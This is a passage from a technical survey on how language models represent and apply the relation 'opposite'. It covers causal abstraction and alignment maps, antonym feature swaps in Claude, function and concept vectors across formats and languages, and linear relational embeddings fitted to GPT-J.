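Researchers have even more freedom with a neural network, since it comes with no syntax. They often connect a network to an algorithm through *causal abstraction*, under which the network implements the algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. For "the opposite of small", the algorithm might have one variable for the relation and another for the content. The researcher picks a layer and an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the layer's activity into a new list of numbers, some standing for the relation and others for the content. The researcher then replaces the relation numbers with those from another run, uses the reversed map to turn the list back into layer activity, and lets the network continue. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these replacements for which the network's answer matches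 the algorithm's.

Whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a choice of alignment, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, some map aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it. They assume that

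- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer
- every layer has some activity that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables
- the network gives the right answers.

These assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If each input produces unique activity in a layer, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that activity, compute the output the algorithm would give, and select activity that leads to that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical discussion of the result, concludes that without limits on the map "every neural network implements every algorithm".

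Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a complex non-linear map, they reached near-perfect accuracy in a 410-million-parameter model at every stage of its training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The map worked even on networks whose connections were still random. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activity, accuracy was near-perfect only in the fully trained model.

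A linear map is therefore a much better guard against finding structure that isn't there, but it isn't a complete one, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear method will also miss any relations that the model stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Testing on new material helps too. The non-linear map had low accuracy when it was trained on one set of names and tested on another. It had fitted those particular names rather than the way the network handles names in general.

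The antonym swaps in Claude are less vulnerable to this problem than one might expect from the theorem, because Anthropic trained the transcoder to reproduce the model's activity, not to make the swaps succeed. But the transcoder has millions of features, so researchers still have plenty of choice about which ones to call the relation.

### Two relations and two contents

An invented example shows what changing one part at a time can and cannot prove. It combines two relations, opposite and synonym, with two contents, "small" and "hot", to make four phrases. One model gives each phrase its own code. Another builds each code from a relation (the first two numbers) and a content (the last two).

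| Phrase | Answer | Unrelated codes | Codes with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite of small | large | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| synonym of small | little | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| opposite of hot | cold | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| synonym of hot | boiling | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

To change the relation in "the opposite of small", a researcher subtracts the code for that phrase and adds the code for "synonym of small". To change the content, they subtract the same code and add the code for "opposite of hot". Both swaps work in both models because each replaces the old phrase's code with the code for the desired phrase. The model with unrelated codes therefore passes the test even though it has no relation part or content part.

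The models differ when the researcher makes both changes at once. With unrelated codes, the result is

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (−1, 1, 0, 0) + (−1, 0, 1, 0) = (−1, 1, 1, 0),

which favours "little" and "cold" equally and gives no support to "boiling". With parts, it is

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (−1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1),

which is the code for "synonym of hot". The difference between the models is in the *interaction term*:

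interaction = code(synonym, hot) − code(synonym, small) − code(opposite, hot) + code(opposite, small).

The interaction is zero when the effect of changing the relation does not depend on the content. Here it is (0, 0, 0, 0) for the codes with parts and (1, −1, −1, 1) for the unrelated codes. A non-zero interaction doesn't prove that there are no parts, since a model could combine a relation and a content by multiplying them. A non-linear map might then recover the parts, but the researcher would have to show that they came from the model and not from the map.

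Anthropic took its synonym features from a prompt about "small" and its heat features from a prompt about opposites, so a model with unrelated codes could have produced the same results in English. Such a model would have been less likely to produce the French and Chinese results. When English synonym features produce a French synonym, they change the relation in a language they didn't come from, which is the same kind of test as the double swap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the relation and the content are each separate from the language. It is weaker evidence that they are separate from each other, although their being on different tokens also suggests this.

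Deng and colleagues did exchange the relation and the content together in Gemma 2 2B. If the two exchanges succeed independently of each other, the double exchange should succeed about as often as the product of the single rates:

- Countries: 96% × 93% ≈ 89%, and the actual rate was 90%.
- Translation: 75% × 98% ≈ 74%, and the actual rate was 64%.
- Verbs: 48% × 23% ≈ 11%, and the actual rate was 19%.

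This is a rough comparison of averages, but the country result is what we would expect if the parts were separate. In translation, the two changes may interfere with each other. The verb rate is higher than predicted, perhaps because exchanges worked for some relations and never for others, so the successes were concentrated in the same few cases.

A model that looks up its answers in a table can pass even a double swap. The table could have a row for each relation, a column for each content and an answer stored in each cell. Changing the row, the column or both would then always give the right answer. Such a model has a relation part and a content part, but "opposite" is only the name of a row, as in Zadrozny's lists. The table has no answer where a cell is empty, so the decisive test needs a word whose opposite the model has never seen.

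Researchers could run this test by training a model on invented adjectives, withholding the opposites of some, and then switching on the "opposite" part for those adjectives. Deng and colleagues used facts and words that the model had already learned, so their double exchange doesn't settle whether the model generalises. The new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment test whether the researchers' map generalises, not whether the model does.

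One could also prefer the shorter explanation. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) note that compositionality limits the form of an explanation but doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Calling a component "a mathematical function", for example, is correct but useless. They propose accepting an explanation only if one could reconstruct from it what each component does, to within a chosen error, and then choosing the simplest explanation that passes. By this standard, a two-by-two experiment can hardly favour parts over a table, because the two relations and two contents add up to four parts, as many as the table has cells. Parts become the shorter explanation only when there are more relations and contents.

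### Activity outside the normal range

The antonym swaps required setting features far above their recorded values. Sutter and colleagues' theorem concerns a stricter kind of intervention, in which the researcher inserts only values that the network can produce from real inputs. They describe this kind as the usual one in practice, but the antonym swaps do not meet its requirement.

Following the rule is not always enough, because a normal value for one part can create an abnormal combination. Suppose a model's activity includes two numbers. The first is −1 for "small" and 1 for "hot", but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 for every word, but if this number rose to 1, a later component would produce "cold". Neither number affects the model's normal answers.

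A researcher looking for a direction that changes the answer might nevertheless settle on (1, 1). The activity for "small" is (−1, 0), and its dot product with this direction is −1. For "hot" the activity is (1, 0) and the dot product is 1. To give "small" the value that belongs to "hot", the researcher adds (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "cold". The change has only activated a mechanism that the model otherwise never uses, so it doesn't show where the model represents the content, even though it seems to. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that patching part of a vector can produce an "interpretability illusion". Sutter and colleagues list this warning among recent criticisms of causal abstraction and also cite a published reply by Wu and colleagues.

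This explanation is less likely for the antonym swaps. The misleading direction in the example came from a search for something that would change the answer, whereas the transcoder's training involved no such search. Dormant mechanisms would also have to produce a fitting synonym in each of three languages. Still, the swaps set features to unnatural strengths, so it is hard to tell how much the model relies on these features in ordinary use.

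Zahedi and colleagues copied a whole vector from another run in their work on antonyms. This avoids the problem at that position because the model did produce the vector, but it may change more than the content. The most convincing result would be a narrow swap that works at normal strength and has the same effect as copying the whole vector.

### Choosing the words and the features

Anthropic's antonym experiment used one pair of relations and one pair of adjectives. Swaps on countries and capitals in other models make it less likely that the result is a fluke, but they cannot show that the antonym features work for "early" or "generous". Showing that would require applying the features found with "small", unchanged, to many other adjectives.

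Benchmarks for interpretability methods already use larger sets of examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included sentences about people giving things to each other, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. For the sentences about people, the organisers kept back a private test set with names and objects that the competitors had not seen. Another task tests whether an intervention is specific enough to isolate one attribute of a city, such as the continent of Paris, from its country and language. A similar test for antonyms would check that changing the relation doesn't change the content, the language, or the model's answers to unrelated questions.

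The entry that did best at locating such variables used non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' result makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from the map and how much from the model. The private names are a partial safeguard, because a map that only fitted the training names should do badly on them.

Critics can also object that the researchers chose the features because they influence the answer, so changing them should change the answer. But influence alone would not explain why the new answer was correct for the new relation or content.

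Selection is a more serious problem if a feature's influence varies between prompts. Nikankin and colleagues, one team in the competition, found that a connection between components can help the model on some examples of a task and hurt it on others. They rescored the connections on many random resamples of the training examples and kept only those whose effect was consistently positive or consistently negative. They also made two other changes to how they selected connections.

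The resulting circuits generally matched the full model well. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, they scored 0.02 for GPT-2 on the sentences about people, compared with 0.03 for a strong existing method. But they did worse than that method on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14. Consistency is a sensible requirement, but these results don't show that it is enough to find the right circuit. The competition also didn't test it on antonyms.

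### What attribution graphs leave out

In their joint post with other laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a trace of a program's execution, because each graph covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They suggest automatically merging graphs from many prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs. For antonyms, one could build graphs for hundreds of adjectives and check whether the same features play the same role each time. A single graph can still suggest which features to test more widely, as the Dallas prompt did for Arora and colleagues.

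Error nodes are another limit. Lindsey and colleagues report that these nodes are so common in many graphs that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. If error nodes contain part of the relation, the named features capture it incompletely, which might be one reason the swaps need unnatural strength.

Transcoders can also break up the geometry of a model's representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them using trigonometric operations on it. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that behave like entries in a lookup table, each responding to particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a transcoder's training rewards it for preserving information but not geometry. It can reproduce the model's outputs on each prompt and still misrepresent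 how the model organises numbers.

This makes it risky to infer a stored table from a graph full of specific features. A model might represent size as a continuous scale and find an opposite by moving to the other end, while the transcoder divides that scale into separate features for "tiny", "small", "large" and "huge". The graph would then look like a list of pairs even though the model uses a general rule. Swapping one feature for another cannot distinguish the two cases, but moving the activity gradually along the scale might, if the opposite moved gradually in the other direction.

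## Is there one representation of "opposite" across wording, format and language?

If a model has a single relation part for "opposite", that part should stay the same when only the wording, format or language of the question changes. The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked in English, French and Chinese, but the three prompts were translations of one another, so only the language varied. A model may also have to work out the relation from examples (hot → cold, big → small) or choose an opposite from a list. To compare the relation part across such prompts, researchers must first extract it from each one.

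### Building a function vector

Most of this research uses a method that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced. Their prompts consist of example pairs followed by a new word, and never mention opposites. For antonyms, the method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and average each attention head's output at the last token.
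2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". The examples no longer show a relation, and the model becomes less likely to give the right opposite of the new word.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure

   effect of the head = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it).

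4. Average each head's effect over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts. The sum is the *function vector* for "antonym".

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built a vector for each task from the outputs of the same 10 attention heads, out of 448. The vectors for antonyms and translation therefore differ only because the heads' outputs differ. These heads mostly attend to the second word of each example pair.

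To test a vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. With a word and no examples in the prompt, the antonym vector made GPT-J produce the right opposite 48% of the time. This figure counts only words whose opposites GPT-J could find when given ten examples. Across six tasks, function vectors raised average accuracy from 6% to 58% in GPT-J and from 8% to 84% in the larger Llama 2 70B.

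The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. It raised the share of continuations containing the right antonym from 2% to 55% after 'The word "x" means', and from 2% to 53% even when the sentence called for a synonym. The vector could therefore override a relation stated explicitly in the prompt. In Claude, the synonym features had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

The vector does more than promote a set of likely answers. Its top words under the logit lens were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general. Another vector built to have the same top 100 words produced the right opposite only 5% of the time. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers have to carry out.

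In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead chose the heads whose outputs differ most from what their average attention would predict. The resulting vectors worked about as well, and finding them required no interventions.

### Adding vectors for two tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first country, copy the last one, or name the capital of either. They built a vector for the fourth task from the other three:

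v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first).

This works only if choosing an item and transforming it contribute separately to the vector. In terms of the earlier example with two relations and two contents, the interaction must be close to zero. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on four such tasks.

| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from the task itself | Vector built from three others |
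|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than ten examples. It helped little with antonyms, but the vector extracted directly from the antonym task did even worse, so the low score doesn't show that "opposite" is unusually hard to combine. Antonyms may be difficult partly because the relation runs in both directions. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), similar vectors had their lowest accuracy, 42%, on two-way mappings.

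### Changes of wording

A function vector still works after small changes in wording, but less well. Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on 20 new templates, which changed the labels and punctuation around each pair. When the prompts contained no examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on these templates from 6% to 40%.

In a larger comparison, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models. The wordings for antonyms included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both on the wording they came from and on the other seven. Synonym vectors were less accurate but also transferred, with 36% on their original wording and 32% on the others.

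Nadaf's vectors are differences between average residual streams with and without examples, not sums of head outputs. His test prompts also name the relation, so an antonym vector only has to strengthen a request already in the prompt, which is easier than supplying the relation on its own.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared showing a model examples with giving it an instruction. Function vectors extracted from the two kinds of prompt relied on sets of attention heads that only partly overlapped, and adding both kinds of vector brought benefits that adding one alone did not. "The opposite of small is" is closer to an instruction than to a list of examples, so function vectors from examples may not capture everything the model uses to answer it.

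### Seven relations in three formats

The most direct test of whether a model has one representation for each relation is by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They used four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The seven relations were

- antonym (hot → cold)
- synonym (big → large)
- category (apple → fruit)
- cause and effect (rain → wet)
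- translation (house → maison)
- present to past tense (run → ran)
- singular to plural (cat → cats).

Each of the seven relations appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English with four lettered options. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

The researchers compared vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.90, although they represented several different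 relations.

The split was therefore between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and changing the language mattered less. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the Llama models, found that function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by relation across languages. In the 2026 study, the function vectors still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the split was not just due to the type of answer.

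#### Could a shared relation be hidden?

A low similarity does not prove that two vectors have nothing in common. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a relation vector r and a format vector f, that all of these are at right angles, and that f is three times as long as r. If r has length 1, then for two different relations in the same format,

similarity = f · f / (r · r + f · f) = 9 / 10 = 0.9,

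and for the same relation in two different formats,

similarity = r · r / (r · r + f · f) = 1 / 10 = 0.1.

These numbers are much like the measured ones, even though every vector for "opposite" contains exactly the same r. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would reveal this shared r.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if the formats share a relation, linear methods can't access it. In Llama 3.1 70B, even the three heads that mattered in all three formats produced nearly orthogonal outputs for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But those outputs were very similar to one another within the multiple-choice format, so a large format component could hide a shared relation there too.

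The effects of two vectors on a model's answers are better evidence of a shared representation than the angle between them. After accounting for the task, Nadaf found that the similarity between two vectors explained at most about one more percentage point of the variation in how well they transferred. He also cites work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors with the same effect on a model's behaviour.

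### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they recorded its output on all 1,050 prompts and calculated the similarity of every pair of outputs. They then measured how closely these similarities matched an ideal pattern, in which two outputs are similar exactly when their prompts share a relation, whatever the format. This technique, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. Adding the outputs of the heads that matched best gives a *concept vector*.

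Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although some trace of the format remained. Some of this stability is expected because the heads were chosen for it. Surprisingly few of these heads also contributed to the function vectors. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 had between zero and four heads in common.

The two kinds of head are only partly separate. With 100 heads in each set, the overlap ranged from 6 to 39 heads across models. The smallest overlap, in Llama 3.1 70B, is still larger than chance, since two random sets of 100 from its 5,120 heads would share about 2. The two kinds of head are also in similar layers.

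#### The opposite of "salty"

To compare what the vectors do, the researchers used ambiguous prompts that mix antonym pairs with English-to-French translations. When one of these prompts ended in "salty", Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate the word without an intervention, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors extracted from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

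| Vector | From English examples | From French examples | From multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | sweet +56, fresh +16 | su +31, dou +27 | opening bracket +53, A +1 |
| Concept vector | sweet +49, fresh +8 | sweet +54, fresh +9 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

The function vector from English examples had the largest effect on "sweet". The one from French examples promoted "su" and "dou", probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", and to a lesser extent "frais" (fresh) and "fade" (bland). These are all reasonable opposites of "salty", so the French vector carried both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket, as if to begin a lettered answer, so it carried the format. It may also have carried the relation, because the choice between options would appear only after the bracket.

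The concept vectors promoted "sweet" in all three cases. Antonyms are a favourable example because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the intervention, but the broader pattern was similar. Function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from prompts in the same format as the test prompt, while concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on format.

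#### Other languages

Function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as much as those from French prompts did. They seem to carry a general signal to use a foreign language, leaving the rest of the prompt to determine which one.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found something similar for translation in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*. They extracted function vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three small models. Each vector also raised the rank of an English word's correct translation in other languages, including Hindi and Japanese. The correct translation could still rank far from first, so this is stronger evidence of a shared signal than of an ability to translate. The models also relied on many of the same heads across target languages. Of the ten most important heads for each target language, 8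 were common to all the languages compared in one model, 7 in another and 6 in the third.

Concept vectors for antonyms seem to carry very little information about language. In another test, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. For "vivo" (alive), adding a concept vector from *English* antonym prompts made the model more likely to answer "muerto" (dead). The vector supplied the relation, leaving the prompt to determine the answer's language.

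### The purest representation is not the main cause

Concept vectors are closer than function vectors to a representation of the relation that stays the same across wording, format and language, but they influence the model's answers much less. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B answered prompts without examples correctly 58% of the time with an added function vector and 2% of the time with an added concept vector. A concept vector can influence the answer when the prompt already contains examples of the relation, but it can rarely make the model apply the relation without them.

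Opiełka and colleagues also measured each head's effect by transferring its output between formats, because the usual measure transfers outputs within one format and might have missed the concept heads for that reason. No concept head ranked in the top five for any combination of formats, and several of the function-vector heads appeared there again. Transferring one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts to English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points, while the largest gain in the reverse direction was 2 points. So at least some of what these heads output in multiple-choice prompts is useful for open-ended questions, even though the function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal.

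The researchers suggest two explanations. Concept heads might detect the relation and function-vector heads might then execute it, or concept heads might belong to a backup mechanism that normally has little effect on the answer.

Some evidence fits the first explanation. In the 2025 study, a model could form the right concept vector and still answer wrongly, which would be expected if detecting a relation and applying it were separate steps. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, using prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". When a model got an analogy wrong, they replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had got right, which changed the outcome in at most 38% of cases. In many of the other cases, the model apparently had the relation but failed to apply it to the new item.

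A backup mechanism could also explain these results. A better test would be to disable the concept heads and see whether the function-vector heads still output the right relation. If they did not, the concept heads would be part of how the model normally reaches the answer.

The method may also have missed purer relation parts. The researchers chose heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, so a head specialized for antonyms alone could have scored low.

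### "Previous" and "next"

Some relations may have no stable representation of this kind. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". One task used familiar sequences, such as Monday → Tuesday or a → b. In the others, the model was given a row of letters or words containing an asterisk and had to output the item just before or after the asterisk.

No head represented these relations consistently across the tasks. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonym and category. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar sequences correctly, and 62% of those with asterisks. The model could therefore do much of what these relations require without a representation that the method was able to find.

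The researchers connect this with poor generalisation. They gave the model puzzles such as "If 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'ghi' become?" Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% or lower when the prompt supplied an alphabet with some letters rearranged, and zero with the most heavily rearranged alphabets. A model with a general representation of "next" should be able to apply it to any order it is given.

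However, the comparison with "opposite" is not quite fair, because a model could reasonably represent "next" as two relations. Tuesday follows Monday in a fixed order that the model has learned, while the word after an asterisk depends only on its position in the prompt. The method also tests only for linear representations, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What probes add

Probes can also compare relations across wordings. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* mostly used prompts that contained both words of a pair, such as "The word A relates to B". The probe classified each pair as antonyms, synonyms, a general and a specific term in either order, or unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on antonyms reached 98% at the best layer, compared with 74% on synonyms. The information was spread over many layers and strongest in the middle of the model.

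The probes' average accuracy across all layers fell from 72% on the original wordings to 47% on a new one, "A occurs with B", but their accuracy at the best layer rose from 84% to 92%. With just the two words and no sentence, accuracy averaged 55% across layers and was 74% at the best layer. So some layers, but not all, represent the relation in a way that carries over to new wording.

The researchers also changed the activity of a few hundred features that the probe relied on. Adding the antonym features to prompts with unrelated words raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. But they measured only the probe's decision, not the model's answer. The prompts also supplied both words, so the results are more relevant to how the model recognises opposites than to how it produces them.

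#### Directions shared with other changes of meaning

A stable representation of "opposite" might also encode other changes in meaning. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, studied six ways of changing a sentence's meaning in four small models. For example, "The company hired new engineers" could become "The company fired new engineers" (antonymy), "did not hire" (negation), or "hired new software engineers" (specification). For each type of change, they recorded how it affected the model's activity and found the four directions that accounted for most of the variation.

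A classifier using these directions could tell the six types apart with 85% to 99% accuracy at the best layer. But the directions overlapped. The researchers measured how strongly changes of one type appear along their own directions, divided by how strongly the other types appear there. This ratio averaged 2.13 for replacing a specific term with a general one, but only 1.03 for negation. For both negation and antonymy it sometimes fell below 1, meaning that the other types appeared more strongly along those directions.

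Interventions also had effects across types. The largest in the study came from adding a direction for specification, which could change the model's judgement about antonym sentences. Some of the shared activity may represent "contradiction", since the model's task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and antonymy and negation both led to a contradiction in these examples. The overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model confuses opposites with other relations.

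Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied negation in more detail in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Function vectors made the models identify the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", about as reliably as they made them produce antonyms. At best, accuracy was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for identifying the words that "not" applies to reached only 0% to 50% accuracy. Those answers often contain several words, which may make them harder to trigger with one vector. Still, the difference matters for compositionality, because a model has to represent both a relation and what it applies to.

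### How this fits with the three-language swaps

The results on format are compatible with the antonym swaps in Claude. The swap prompts were all open-ended and differed only in language, and function vectors from open-ended prompts also group by relation across languages. The Spanish test of concept vectors gave a similar result, with an intervention from English supplying the relation and the prompt determining the language. It is still unknown whether Claude's antonym features would also work in a multiple-choice question.

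Claude's features partly resemble both concept vectors, because they work across languages, and function vectors, because they can change the answer, although only at unnatural strength. The features come from Anthropic's transcoder, which approximates the MLPs, whereas function vectors and concept vectors come from attention heads. The MLP features could depend on either set of heads, or on both.

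If a model has one part for "opposite" in open-ended questions and another in multiple-choice questions, "the opposite of small" could still be compositional in each format, as long as the same relation part combined with "small", "hot" and every other suitable word. But the model would have learned the relation twice. What it learned about opposites in one format would not automatically be available in the other, and it would gain less from representing the relation and the content separately.

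Researchers could test this by repeating the swap in a new format. They would take synonym features from the open-ended prompt about "small" and add them to a multiple-choice question asking for the opposite of that word, with "large" and "little" among the options. If the model switched from the letter for "large" to the letter for "little", the same relation part would work in both formats.

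## How is the relation applied to the word?

A model that represents "opposite" and "small" separately still needs a way to combine them to get "large". It might add a fixed vector to its representation of "small", or multiply that representation by a matrix. It might use "opposite" to direct attention to "small" and convert the word as it copies it. Or it might look up the answer in a stored pair of opposites. The evidence on opposites best fits a mixture of these, in which "opposite" directs certain attention heads to the word and a matrix inside those heads does much of the reversing.

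### Why adding an offset is not enough

The simplest mechanism is to add a fixed vector, or *offset*, to the word's vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that relations between word vectors, such as country to capital, roughly work this way. For example, the offset that leads from "France" to "Paris" also leads from "Italy" to somewhere near "Rome". According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), later work found that offsets capture encyclopedic relations like this one better than lexicographic relations (the kind a dictionary or thesaurus lists), such as antonymy.

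A small example shows why opposites are difficult for this method. Let the first number in a vector be a word's position on the scale of size, and let the second stand for whatever "small" and "large" have in common:

small = (−1, 0.4) and large = (1, 0.4).

The offset (2, 0) takes "small" to "large", but it takes "large" to something larger still:

(−1, 0.4) + (2, 0) = (1, 0.4)

(1, 0.4) + (2, 0) = (3, 0.4).

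No other offset would do better. If adding b took "small" to "large" and "large" to "small", adding it twice to "small" would give "small" again. Then 2b = 0, so b = 0, and the two words would have the same vector.

A reflection avoids the problem. It reverses the sign of the first number and leaves the second alone:

(x, y) → (−x, y).

This reflection takes "small" to "large" and "large" to "small", and applying it twice returns the original word, as "the opposite of the opposite of small" should. It is multiplication by the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1). One matrix can also work for many scales. If temperature had its own number, a matrix that reversed both size and temperature would also turn "hot" into "cold". Offsets, by contrast, would have to differ for each scale and each direction.

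Adding a function vector can make a model produce opposites, but the vector seems only to start a computation that later layers carry out. An offset can therefore represent the relation without being the step that applies it to the word.

#### What a single task vector can do

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* explains one limit on such vectors. It tested prompts whose examples run in both directions, as in a list that mixes English-to-French and French-to-English pairs. The model often did well with the examples in the prompt. When a single task vector replaced them, the model confused the two directions and was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

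The explanation uses a simplified form of attention. In this model, the task vector acts like one example that blends all the examples in the prompt. Call the two halves of this blended example a and b. For a new word x, the output is

answer = b · (a · x),

where a · x is a dot product and therefore a single number. Every answer lies along the direction of b, whatever the word. Mathematicians say that a matrix with this property has *rank* one.

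If such a matrix takes x to y and also y to x, then x and y both lie along b, and applying the matrix twice returns the original vector. So y must be either x or −x. The paper identifies y = x with copying a word and y = −x with antonyms, and these two tasks were the only notable exceptions to the failure. The symmetry of antonyms therefore does not by itself make them hard for a single vector.

Treating antonyms as exact negatives is an idealisation. Real antonyms have a lot in common, just as "small" and "large" in the example above both have 0.4 as their second number. A rank-one matrix also cannot reverse both size and temperature if they lie along different directions, because all its outputs fall on one line. The real model's success with antonyms probably depends on other steps too.

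### Fitting a matrix to the model

The idea of representing a relation by a matrix is older than language models. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed it around 2000 under the name *linear relational embedding*. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models work in a similar way, mainly using GPT-J. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by

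LRE(s) = β · W · s + b.

Here s is the vector at the subject word (such as "small") in an intermediate layer, W is a matrix, b is an offset, and β is a number that corrects the scale. The result should be close to the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "large".

They did not train W. They calculated it from the model's derivative, as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt that expresses the relation, with seven worked examples before the word. Record s and the final vector, F(s).
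2. Calculate the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each number in F(s) changes when each number in s changes slightly. This is W for that word.
3. Set b = F(s) − W · s, so that the approximation is exact for that word.
4. Repeat for eight words and average the results.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with s = 2 and F(s) = 7, and that raising s by 0.01 raises F(s) by 0.03. Then W = 3 and b = 7 − 6 = 1, so the approximation is 3s + 1. In practice, the derivative underestimated how much the output changes from one word to another, so Hernandez and colleagues compensated by setting β to 2.25 for GPT-J.

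They scored each matrix in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often it predicts the same next token as the full model for new subjects. *Causality* tests whether running the matrix backwards shows how to change the model's answer. To change the answer for "small" from "large" to "cold", for instance, they would calculate

change in s = W⁻¹ · (vector for "cold" − vector for "large"),

add this to the model's vector for "small", and check whether the model answered "cold". The table gives GPT-J's scores on some of the 47 relations.

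| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 69% | 86% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

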